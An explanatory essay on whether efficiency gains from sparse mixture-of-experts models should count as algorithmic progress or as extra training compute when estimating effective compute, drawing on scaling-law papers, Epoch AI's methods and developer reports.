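# Whether efficiency gains from sparse models count as algorithmic progress in estimates of effective compute

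## Training operations, effective compute and mixture-of-experts models

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers estimate it separately from growth in computation because companies get more computation by buying chips and running them for longer, but get better algorithms by doing research. Most estimates multiply the two gains to get growth in effective compute. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are hard to place in this calculation. They store many more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than they use on any one token (a word or a piece of a word), whereas a conventional dense model uses all its parameters on every token. An MoE model predicts text as well as a dense model after fewer training operations, and an analyst can treat the saving as a better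 algorithm or as extra compute, depending on how they count operations.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the number of operations that a training run performs, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication in the format that chips use for fractional numbers. The notation 1e25 means a one followed by 25 zeros. The first model with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP in the public dataset kept by the research organisation Epoch AI was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

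For a dense language model the count follows from two quantities, the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. The model reads a token and predicts the next one. In this forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

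$$C \approx 6ND$$

A dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.7e22 FLOP. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which deliberately leaves out two things. Its $N$ excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers (vectors). It also omits the part of the cost of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, that grows with the length of text processed at once. Under the paper's full formula, for a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, that part is about 2% of the parameter term when the text is 1,024 tokens long, the length used for most of the paper's models. At 131,072 tokens it would be more than two and a half times the parameter term. This is why the guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the rule only for training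 on shorter texts.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its dataset, uses the same rule when a developer has published enough detail. Otherwise, Epoch's staff multiply chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30–50% in large distributed runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, they multiplied 2,500 days on a V100 chip by 125 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 0.3 to get 8.1e21 FLOP. They make no adjustment for numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, and even a dense model's FLOP count depends on a decision about which differences between operations to ignore.

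### What an MoE layer does with a token

Most language models are Transformers, stacks of layers that alternate between attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some or all of the feed-forward networks, each with a router and a set of networks of the same size or smaller, called experts.

The router works in a few steps. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a small matrix $W$ to get one score per expert, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest weights, runs only those, multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. In the notation of *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026), slightly simplified:

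$$f(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} S_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad S(x) = \text{softmax}(xW^{\top})$$

Here $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $S_i$ its weight. Experts outside the top $k$ add nothing to the sum, so the chips never compute them. Some designs also include shared experts that run on every token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, a large study from the Chinese company Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned their training settings on a layout with 64 ordinary experts, four of them active per token, plus one shared expert.

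Each token uses only some of the experts, but other tokens in the same batch use different ones, so over a training run all the parameters learn, each from a fraction of the text. The blog post *Mixture of Experts* argues that this helps because designers can add parameters to an MoE model without adding compute per token, whereas in a dense model the two rise together, and because most language models seem to have too few parameters for the compute that goes into them. It rejects the common explanation that the experts become specialists, calling it a kind of anthropomorphism.

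The sparsity ratio of a model is its total parameters divided by its active parameters, those it uses on one token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "sparsity" for the share of experts that are inactive, so a model with one of eight experts active has a sparsity of 87.5%. A model's sparsity ratio is lower than its ratio of total to active experts, because attention and the other ordinary parts of the network run on every token. For example, Ling-mini-beta, which Tian and colleagues built to test a prediction about designs that activate one in 32 experts (3.1%), has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active, a sparsity ratio of about 21.

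Since the chips execute only the active part, active parameters $N_a$ take the place of total parameters in the rule:

$$C \approx 6N_aD$$

Abnar and colleagues checked this simpler formula against a fuller one that adds the operations for attention and the output layer. The ratio between the two stayed close to one at every sparsity level they tried, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The fuller formula omits the router, the only component whose operations grow with the total number of experts. It does so because those operations are negligible when the experts are few relative to the length of the token's vector. Epoch AI also counts only the active experts.

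Neither formula covers memory. A cluster has to store all the experts and move their data between chips, whether or not a given token uses them. Abnar and colleagues list this overhead among the limitations of their study, since it may rise with sparsity. It is the main reason to doubt that inactive parameters use no extra resources, but FLOP counts don't include it.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

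Researchers usually compare language model designs by their loss, an average penalty that is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises. Kaplan and colleagues found that for their best-configured dense models, loss was proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, which gives a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. Doubling the compute lowered the loss by a little over 3%.

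A better method moves that line. Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* presents the improvement as a shift to the left, since the same performance now takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the compute multiplier. To measure it, fix a loss, find how much compute the older method needs to reach it and how much the newer one needs, and divide the first number by the second. The older method is the reference algorithm, and a multiplier has no meaning without one. For MoE models with a dense reference, Tian and colleagues define the ratio formally and call it efficiency leverage:

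$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}} \quad \text{at equal loss}$$

Both sides of the ratio refer to compute-optimal models, meaning that the developer has divided the budget between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. The best division differs between MoE and dense models, so using the same one for both would distort the ratio. At a budget of 1e20 FLOP, counting only the forward pass as Tian and colleagues do, their fitted formulas give the MoE model about one and a half times as many tokens as the dense model and about two-thirds of the operations per token.

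Comparing training methods by compute rather than by loss is useful because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a method with a compute multiplier of 3 lowers the loss by only about 5% at the same compute, so the change in loss is a poor guide to how useful the method is. Converting loss to compute also magnifies errors, and with that exponent a 1% error in the measured loss changes the multiplier by about 22%.

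The same quantity has other names. *Towards Greater Leverage* uses its own term, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calls it the compute-equivalent gain. The 2023 paper finds cases where a smaller model with an improvement outperforms a larger one without it, and takes the difference in their training compute as the size of the gain, or sometimes only as a lower bound. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses "compute multiplier" more loosely. He illustrates a multiplier of 2 with a result that costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and says that new generations of hardware have the same effect. The argument over sparsity is about training operations, and a multiplier measured in operations, unlike one measured in dollars, does not rise when chips get cheaper.

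Effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier, or the compute that someone using only the reference algorithm would have needed for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates its growth from a formula that relates a dense model's loss to its parameter count $N$ and number of training tokens $D$. The paper assumes that "effective" parameters and "effective" data grow exponentially with the calendar year. Because $C \approx 6ND$, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of their growth rates. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The formula takes one value of $N$ per model, but a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two candidates, its total parameters and the parameters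 active for each token. The choice changes how much of the model's performance is attributed to its size and how much to the passage of time.

All of this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If their slopes differ, the multiplier changes with the amount of compute, so any single figure holds only at one scale, as *Gradient Updates* acknowledges. The example below assumes that the multiplier is known at the relevant scale.

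### One model, three counts

A hypothetical MoE model has 100 billion active parameters and 800 billion in total, a sparsity ratio of 8. Training it on about 16.7 trillion tokens takes 1e25 FLOP by the rule for active parameters. If a compute-optimal dense model would need three times as much compute to reach the same loss, the multiplier for sparsity is 3.

An analyst could record this run's training compute as any of three values. The run executed 1e25 operations. Its loss-matched dense compute, meaning the operations the dense model would need to reach the same loss, is 3e25. Using total parameters in the original rule, $6ND$, gives 8e25, which overstates the operations performed.

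| Way of counting | Training compute | Multiplier that goes with it | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed operations | 1e25 | 3 | 3e25 |
| Loss-matched dense compute | 3e25 | 1 | 3e25 |
| All parameters | 8e25 | 3/8 | 3e25 |

The first two rows agree because the saving from sparsity appears once in each. It is in the multiplier in the first row and already in the compute figure in the second. The second row's sparsity multiplier therefore has to be 1, since a dense model needs exactly 3e25 to do the work that figure is supposed to represent. The third row can be made to agree too, but only with a multiplier below 1, which would record the change from dense to sparse as a loss of efficiency.

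Real models show the same ordering. Ling-mini-beta reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters when both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The rule gives about 5e21 FLOP for Ling-mini-beta's active parameters, 1.05e23 for all its parameters, and 3.7e22 for the dense model. Tian and colleagues also cite DeepSeekMoE, which has 2.8 billion active parameters out of 16 billion and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. In both cases the dense equivalent lies between the active and total counts, and Tian and colleagues conclude that neither count alone is a reliable guide to performance.

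An analyst can mistakenly count the saving twice. Entering 3e25 and then applying the multiplier of 3 gives an effective compute of 9e25, three times too high. Starting from 8e25 gives 2.4e26, eight times too high. This mistake is easier to make when the analyst takes the compute figure from a source that does not state its convention and the multiplier from another source.

Missing data is one likely source of double counting. When a developer publishes little about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from benchmark scores, by fitting a curve to models whose compute is known and reading off the compute that corresponds to the score. If the known models are mostly dense and the unknown one is an MoE model, the estimate will be close to loss-matched dense compute, even though it appears in the same column as counts of executed operations. Multiplying it by a sparsity gain would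 then count the gain twice. Epoch AI advises fitting such curves to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, which limits the problem, and excludes these estimates from analyses of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

Effective compute is 3e25 FLOP either way, as long as the accounting is consistent, and that total is enough for a rough estimate of how good the model is. The disagreement is over whether to count the run as 1e25 FLOP with an algorithm three times as good as the dense one, or as 3e25 FLOP with no algorithmic gain from sparsity.

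The classification matters to forecasters because they project raw compute and algorithmic efficiency separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth of about 4.5 times a year in the raw compute of notable frontier training runs with a gain of roughly 3 times a year in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year. If spending on chips slows, growth in raw compute will slow too, but algorithmic progress might continue, so assigning a gain to the wrong factor leads to a wrong forecast. The classification also matters to the debate over whether automated AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips, which depends on algorithmic efficiency. Regulators, on the other hand, look only at raw compute. A law that applies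 above a fixed number of FLOP doesn't adjust for algorithmic efficiency, and the developer of the example model would want to know whether its run counts as 1e25, 3e25 or 8e25.

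## The view that sparsity is algorithmic progress, measured as a compute multiplier

The simplest way to record the example run is to count the 1e25 FLOP its chips performed and credit the factor of 3 to the algorithm. Estimates of AI progress often do this without arguing for it, because their methods credit algorithms with any progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. There is also a good argument for doing it deliberately.

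### Why a router resembles other design choices

A researcher can calculate the operations executed in a training run from the model's active parameters and the number of training tokens, and can roughly check the result from which chips ran and for how long. The loss-matched dense compute of the same run depends on a second model that, in most cases, nobody trained. To find it, a researcher has to train a series of dense models, fit a curve and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the MoE model's loss. A different dense design would give a different answer. Because the multiplier is already a comparison between two methods, it makes sense to keep that uncertainty there and out of the compute figure.

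The savings from routing are also hard to separate from other savings that analysts don't count as compute. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its language model of that name, describes a network in which five of every six attention layers relate a token only to others within a window of 512. On a long text this skips most pairs of tokens. Every second feed-forward layer sends each token to 8 of 512 experts, which skips most of that layer's parameters. An analyst who added back the operations that the router avoids would need a reason not to add back those that the attention window avoids. Many designs are efficient because they leave out work that an older design did.

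The Chinchilla scaling law is a precedent for counting sparsity as algorithmic progress. This 2022 result led developers to train smaller models on more text, using the same hardware and the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues calculated that a developer using the new rule needed 1.75 times less compute to reach the same loss at the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about 4 times less at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. They treat this reduction as an algorithmic gain. An MoE developer also changes how the operations are used, by choosing a different set of parameters for each token.

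Developers also had to do research to get the gain. Microsoft AI's researchers found that, for spreading tokens evenly among experts, how they averaged expert usage across the cluster mattered much more than which balancing formula they used. They also found that experiments can favour different designs depending on whether overloaded experts drop tokens. Other developers can use published findings like these without buying more chips to run more operations. The argument is weaker for memory, because a model that uses 34.7 billion parameters at a time still needs hardware to store all 962 billion.

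### A common unit for different improvements

To count sparsity as an algorithmic gain, a researcher has to express the benefit of a better architecture in FLOP. Tom Davidson and three colleagues set out a method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The benchmarks for these techniques had different units, and there is no obvious way to compare 10% greater accuracy on a mathematics test with 10% greater accuracy on a test of general knowledge, so they converted each gain into a compute multiplier. The method compares models with and without the improvement at equal compute $C$ instead of equal loss. The gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the compute that the unimproved method would need to match the better result.

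Tian and colleagues call this ratio efficiency leverage when it is measured for an MoE layer. The gain from sparsity is easier to measure than the gains from most techniques in the 2023 paper, because a researcher can train both models from scratch. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had to settle for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

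Their definition measures the gain relative to a model family, because the relation between compute and capability differs between families. Any report of a multiplier for sparsity therefore has to describe the dense models used as the baseline. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Their most extreme case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human feedback. Its gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and zero on many others.

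### One curve through 231 models

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole field. They collected about 410 language models from 226 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on three standard text datasets: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank. The method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, which were available for about 231 models. To stop a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed roughly 50 more models.

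They started from the Chinchilla law for dense models, in which the loss $L$ falls towards a floor $E$ as the parameter count $N$ and the dataset size $D$ grow. They then let the effective size of both quantities grow with the publication date $Y$, measured from a reference year $Y_0$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

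$A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents $\alpha_{\text{param}}$ and $\beta_{\text{data}}$ measure how much a larger model and a larger dataset help. The two "year" coefficients measure how much the loss falls with the passage of time alone, with $N$ and $D$ held fixed. Dividing one kind by the other gives doubling times, in years, for effective parameters and effective data, which combine into a doubling time for effective compute:

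$$T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

Their preferred version sets $E$ to zero because the data are not enough to estimate it. They chose this version from about 90 variants by testing how well each predicted models left out of the fit. It gives a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best variants gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

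The fit is much less informative about where the progress came from. The central estimates of the coefficients imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters only about every twelve years, which would mean that almost all the progress came from better use of text. But neither "year" coefficient is statistically significant on its own. A higher estimate of one goes with a lower estimate of the other, and only the combined rate is stable. The parameter term therefore can't be used to measure the effect of MoE layers, even though an MoE layer changes how a model uses its parameters.

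Ho and colleagues extrapolate the trend from 2014 to 2023 and get an algorithmic gain of about 22,000 times. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which implies that effective compute grew about 22 billion times. They call the extrapolation naive and note that no gain in their dataset reaches even 10,000 times. The total is also very sensitive to the doubling time and the length of the period. At 8.4 months per doubling, the gain is about 20,000 times over ten years and about 7,400 times over nine. Over ten years, the two ends of the confidence interval for the doubling time give gains of about 340 times and about 100 million times.

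### Whether the data include sparse models

Ho and colleagues don't report whether any of the 231 models is an MoE model. They excluded five kinds of model, including models that retrieve text from a database, compressed models and models trained to imitate a larger one. They did so because these techniques can change the ratio of parameters to data that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget. Tian and colleagues found that MoE layers change that ratio too, but MoE models are not among the five excluded kinds. Ho and colleagues mention MoE only in the paper's limitations, where they note that their scaling law describes dense models and that GPT-4 is rumoured to be an MoE model. They expect their main results to hold anyway, partly because other architectures also improve smoothly with scale.

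The rule for any sparse model that did enter the dataset was to use the parameter count its developers reported, and MoE developers often emphasize the total. If the example model had been entered with its active count, it would look three times as efficient as a dense model with that many parameters, or roughly 13 months ahead of the trend at 8.4 months per doubling. With its total count, it would look less than half as efficient as a dense model, or about 12 months behind the trend.

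This probably matters little for the eight-month figure. More than half of the models are not Transformers, and about 80% of those with known training compute used less than 1e22 FLOP. It matters much more for anyone who extends the method to recent models, many of which are sparse. On the first view, the method works only if the analyst enters active parameters.

### How sparsity ends up in the algorithm term

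Other estimates use training compute directly instead of parameters and data. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, they need a compute estimate, a measure of capability and a release date for each model. The simplest version takes a fixed level of capability and measures how fast the compute that models needed to reach it fell over time. The result depends on how that compute was recorded.

Epoch AI's staff count only the active experts of an MoE model, so their database records executed operations. Microsoft's model has 34.7 billion active parameters and its main training run covered 30 trillion tokens, so by this method the run took about 6.2e24 FLOP. Counting all 962 billion parameters would give 1.7e26 FLOP, about 28 times as much.

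The estimates that staff make from chip-time also measure executed operations, since chips do no arithmetic for inactive experts, but the assumed utilisation may be slightly off for sparse models. Microsoft AI compared its layout with one that puts MoE layers throughout the network, and the alternative took roughly a quarter more time per operation. An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in Epoch AI's best entries, which it labels "confident" when the true value is 90% likely to be within a factor of 3 of the estimate.

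Suppose a dense model reaches some benchmark score with 3e25 FLOP, and a year later an MoE model reaches it with 1e25. The analyst reports a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency because the compute needed has fallen to a third, and doesn't need to identify sparsity as the cause. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) or cleaner data could have produced the same result. The algorithm term is a residual, the part of the improvement left over after accounting for recorded compute.

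A residual can be broken down if the data allow it. Ho and colleagues did this for the Transformer by adding a factor to the formula that lowers the predicted loss for the 103 Transformers in the dataset but not for the other 127 models. They then calculated that a non-Transformer would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This is about a fifth of the total algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale. The same method would work for sparsity in a dataset with enough MoE models of known active size. But the interval for the Transformer is very wide even with more than a hundred models in each group, and published comparisons show a smaller gain from sparsity. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the method can't reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations.

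In practice, then, sparsity counts as algorithmic progress by default. This is consistent with the first view but is not independent evidence for it, and the residual has other problems:

- It contains more than architecture. The author of the newsletter thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.
- In the formula used by Ho and colleagues it depends only on the date, so a dense model and an MoE model released in the same month get the same credit. Some of the gain from sparsity then raises the trend and some ends up in the error. The newsletter cites a criticism by Parker Whitfill that assuming equally good software at every company could bias the estimated growth rate, perhaps making it as much as nine times too high.
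- The gain may change with the amount of compute, which a single trend over time leaves out.

### How developers use multipliers

Developers can measure efficiency gains directly by running the comparison, so they don't have to rely on residuals. Amodei writes that every frontier AI company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10. His first example is changes to the Transformer architecture. He also lists pushing mixture of experts further among the innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performed close to leading American models at lower cost. He argues that this lower cost fit the existing trend. He estimates that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek-V3 was about a factor of 2 behind the American models of a year earlier, so a training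 cost about 8 times lower than theirs would have been on trend. On his account, sparsity is therefore one of the ordinary sources of the trend.

The blog post *Compute Multipliers* explains their value to companies by comparing them to extra chips. A method that is 20% more efficient is worth slightly more than 20% more chips, because communication between chips might make the larger cluster only 18% faster. For a company with 4,000 chips at $25,000 each, a 5% improvement is worth about $5 million. According to the post, Amodei raised the subject in interviews about information security because he considers unpublished multipliers among Anthropic's most valuable secrets.

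Microsoft AI gives a detailed account of the procedure. Its researchers train a "ladder" of models, from 365 million active parameters up to about 36 billion, and keep the number of training tokens per active parameter constant. They fit a curve to the losses of the current design, $L = f(C) = AC^{-\alpha} + E$, where $C$ is the training cost. A candidate design then reaches loss $L'$ at cost $C'$, and its efficiency gain is

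$$EG = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

The numerator is the compute the current design needs to reach the candidate's loss, so this ratio is the compute-equivalent gain with the company's latest design as the reference algorithm. The researchers repeat the test at several sizes, because an apparent benefit often shrinks as compute grows. When they accept a change, it becomes part of the next baseline.

Microsoft's researchers usually measure cost in FLOP and deliberately ignore how fast the chips execute them. Engineers have spent years optimising the code for established architectures, so a new design can train more slowly simply because nobody has optimised it yet. When the researchers need to know what will work on their current system, they use training time instead. The choice of measure affected their comparison of two ways to distribute sparsity. Microsoft's layout alternates very sparse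 MoE layers with dense ones, while the more common alternative uses moderately sparse MoE layers throughout. With about the same ratio of total to active parameters, the alternative had an efficiency gain of 0.94 relative to Microsoft's layout when measured in FLOP, or 1.03 if one expert ran on every token. Measured in training time, the gains were only 0.73 and 0.82. Microsoft chose the alternating layout, which is almost no better as an algorithm but trains faster on its chips.

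The researchers also varied the number of experts while keeping eight active per token. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave an average FLOP efficiency multiplier of about 1.19, and 1,024 gave about 1.35. They still chose 512, to balance quality against training and inference efficiency. Extra sparsity evidently had drawbacks for them that the FLOP multiplier doesn't capture.

These figures support the first view in one respect, since a company with a large budget to spend treats the number of experts as a design variable and measures its effect in executed operations. They don't show how much MoE models gain over dense ones, because every design in the comparison was already sparse. They also don't automatically apply to the final model, which was trained on about 865 tokens per active parameter because Microsoft wanted a smaller model that would be cheaper to run. The architecture tests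 used 100 to 200, close to the compute-optimal amount.

### Whether loss measures the right thing

All these multipliers depend on loss, but most people who use a model care whether it can write working code or answer a question correctly. A sparse model might lower the average loss by getting better at predicting rare facts without improving as much at reasoning. The multiplier would then exaggerate the gain on some tasks and understate it on others. Amodei himself calls scaling-curve numbers a crude average that ignores many details.

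Microsoft's results show that the gain from sparsity does vary with the kind of text. Its researchers measured loss on nearly 40 private benchmarks in five categories:

| Category | 512 experts | 1,024 experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Science, technology and engineering | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Mathematics | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Code | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Multilingual | 1.09 | 1.13 |
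| Weighted average | 1.19 | 1.35 |

*Efficiency gain in FLOP relative to 256 experts, with eight active per token.*

Increasing the number of experts to 1,024 saved about 29% of the compute on general knowledge and about 11% on multilingual text. The average reflects Microsoft's priorities, since half the weight is on code and 5% is on multilingual text. Weighting the five categories equally would give a multiplier of about 1.32, so Microsoft's choice of weights makes little difference. But a company that cared mainly about multilingual text would get a much smaller multiplier from the same experiment.

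Microsoft's researchers give several reasons for using loss anyway. Task scores are sensitive to things that have little to do with ability. Models usually learn to handle multiple-choice questions only at surprisingly large scale, so a small model can fail a question even if it has learned the answer. One mathematics benchmark requires answers in a particular format, and one coding benchmark mixes two conventions for marking the end of a line. Loss avoids much of this because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so one mistake doesn't lead to others. Measuring loss also takes little enough compute that it can be done for every model on the ladder.

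This is a good reply on the question of classification. If loss is a poor guide to task performance, the size of the multiplier is uncertain, but that is no reason to count the gain as compute instead of algorithmic progress. Loss-matched dense compute would have the same problem, since it also relies on matching losses. Executed operations are the only quantity in the calculation that doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark.

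The reply doesn't establish how large the gain is on tasks. A gain in every category suggests that sparsity acts more like extra training compute, which tends to help on all benchmarks, than like InstructGPT's fine-tuning, which helped enormously on some and not at all on others. But the gains in all five categories are measured in loss, and a model's accuracy after further training on reasoning or coding could change by a different amount. A multiplier for sparsity should therefore be reported with the reference algorithm, the benchmarks used and the weight given to each. The 1.35 in the table, for example, applies to a company that gives half its weight to code.

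## The view that sparsity changes what counts as compute

An analyst can also include the factor of 3 in the compute figure, so that the example run counts as 3e25 FLOP. Many researchers use parts of this view, such as when they compare an MoE model with a dense model of the same total size. Few defend it in print, though, and the only sustained argument seems to be in two papers by one author. Lu (2026), *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the current version.

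### Logical compute

Lu starts from the usual scaling law for compute-optimal models:

$$L(C) \approx L_{\min} + K C^{-\kappa}$$

The loss $L$ falls towards a floor $L_{\min}$ as compute $C$ grows. The exponent $\kappa$ is small, so each further reduction takes far more compute than the last. Lu (2025) calculated in *The Race to Efficiency* that with an exponent of 0.048, lowering the loss by 32% takes roughly 3,000 times as much compute.

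Companies have kept moving down this curve anyway, and the law has kept working while they changed architectures and number formats. Lu explains this by arguing that $C$ was never a record of what particular chips did. He reads it as logical compute, the work that the model would take in a dense version with one number format throughout. The energy that a company spends to deliver that work is a separate quantity:

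$$PT = \frac{C_{\text{logical}}}{E_{\text{logical}}}$$

Here $P$ is power and $T$ is time, so their product is energy. $E_{\text{logical}}$ is efficiency, in logical FLOP per joule. Lu splits it into factors for the chips, the number format, the architecture, and the systems that schedule work and move data, though he admits that these factors interact. Sparsity belongs to the architecture factor. On this account, an MoE design delivers the same compute for less energy rather than reducing the compute of a training run.

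Lu sets things up this way because the law needs a fixed baseline. If an analyst counts only the operations that sparse models execute and refits the law to them, the constant $K$ gets smaller and the new fit no longer shows the saving. After several such refits, nobody could tell from the fitted laws how much engineers had achieved. He therefore keeps the dense model as a "counterfactual anchor", though he does not expect companies to go on training dense models.

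This is a good argument against refitting the law and discarding the old one. It is a weaker argument against counting executed operations and reporting a multiplier, because a better router doesn't change what an executed operation is, and the multiplier already measures the saving against a named dense reference algorithm.

Lu's argument from number formats is stronger. Ordinary FLOP counts already ignore the savings from lower precision, and Lu wants analysts to treat routing the same way. But the two cases are not quite alike, because a chip does execute a 16-bit operation, whereas it never executes the operations that a router skips.

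Lu still regards sparsity as an efficiency gain, but he objects to lowering the compute figure to reflect that gain. As one example of an efficiency trend, he cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months.

### The choice of dense reference model

Lu's definition does not specify which dense model to compare with an MoE model. It could be one with the same total number of parameters or one that reaches the same loss. The two choices give very different answers for the example model, which has a sparsity ratio of 8 and a multiplier of 3. The table assumes, for illustration, that the cluster executes 5e11 operations per joule, so the run uses about 5.6 gigawatt-hours however the analyst counts.

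| What the analyst counts | Compute (FLOP) | FLOP per joule | Architecture factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed operations | 1e25 | 5e11 | 1 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 3e25 | 1.5e12 | 3 |
| Dense model with the same total parameters | 8e25 | 4e12 | 8 |

A factor of 3 is about 1.6 efficiency doublings, and a factor of 8 is three. At one doubling every 16 months, the switch to MoE would be worth about two years of progress if the reference has the same loss, and four years if it has the same total parameters.

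In the 2025 paper, Lu defined logical compute as $6ND$, with $N$ as all the parameters of the model. He rejected counting only active parameters because he thought this would mix up the model's full capacity with the savings from using part of it, and would make an efficient design look artificially small. He also rejected the argument that an "effective" model size would be more accurate, because such a measure hides parameters that still exist and still give the model capacity to generalise. The 2026 paper is less definite. It refers to the work implied by the model's own dense passes, which suggests total parameters, but it also says that engineers try to preserve the loss that a dense reference model would have reached.

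His central claim is that one law holds across architectures once $C$ means logical compute, and this requires logical compute to be the training compute of the dense model with the same loss. If the analyst instead counts total parameters and enters 8e25 FLOP for the example model, the law predicts the loss of a dense model trained with 8e25 FLOP, but the example model only matches a dense model trained with 3e25. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, the predicted loss is about 5% too low. Real models show the same problem. Counted by total parameters, Ling-mini-beta's training took 2.8 times as much compute as that of the dense model whose loss it roughly matched. The size of the error depends on the sparsity ratio, so a single curve wouldn't fit MoE models of different designs.

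Matching on loss puts every model on the curve by construction, because the analyst reads the compute figure off the dense curve. No sparse model could therefore contradict the law. Lu presents it as remarkable that the law holds across architectures, and as something that needs explaining. But if logical compute is loss-matched, this follows partly from the definition.

Matching models on performance predates Lu's papers. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) defines the "effective parameter count" of a sparse model as the size of the dense model that performs equally well. With this conversion, a single power law describes both dense and sparse models. Its numerical values hold only for training on 130 billion tokens, the amount used for every model in the study. In 2025, Lu cites the effective parameter count as the kind of effective size he rejects, although his law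 requires it.

Lu's own case study shows how much the choice matters. He compares DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with Meta's Llama 3, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. He divides each model's logical compute by its chip-hours and reports that DeepSeek-V3 was 17 times more efficient, but his inputs give a ratio of about 170. He also wrongly uses 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 3, whereas Meta reported about 15 trillion. With Meta's figure, the ratio is about 23.

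Most of the factor of 23 comes from counting inactive parameters. *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that run MoE models, lists 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3. Counting all 671 billion multiplies the result by 18. DeepSeek-V3's chips executed only about 1.25 times as many operations per hour as Llama 3's.

### Counting total parameters without the theory

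Other researchers also measure size by total parameters, but not for Lu's reasons. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares small MoE models with dense models at equal computation per token and at equal total parameters. At equal computation, the MoE models had 0.5% and 1.1% lower perplexity, but the dense models had feed-forward layers with only 12 or 48 neurons, which nobody would deploy. The paper calls the comparison at equal total parameters the "proper" one. That choice is reasonable for a developer with a fixed amount of memory, but it doesn't imply that the inactive parameters did any computation.

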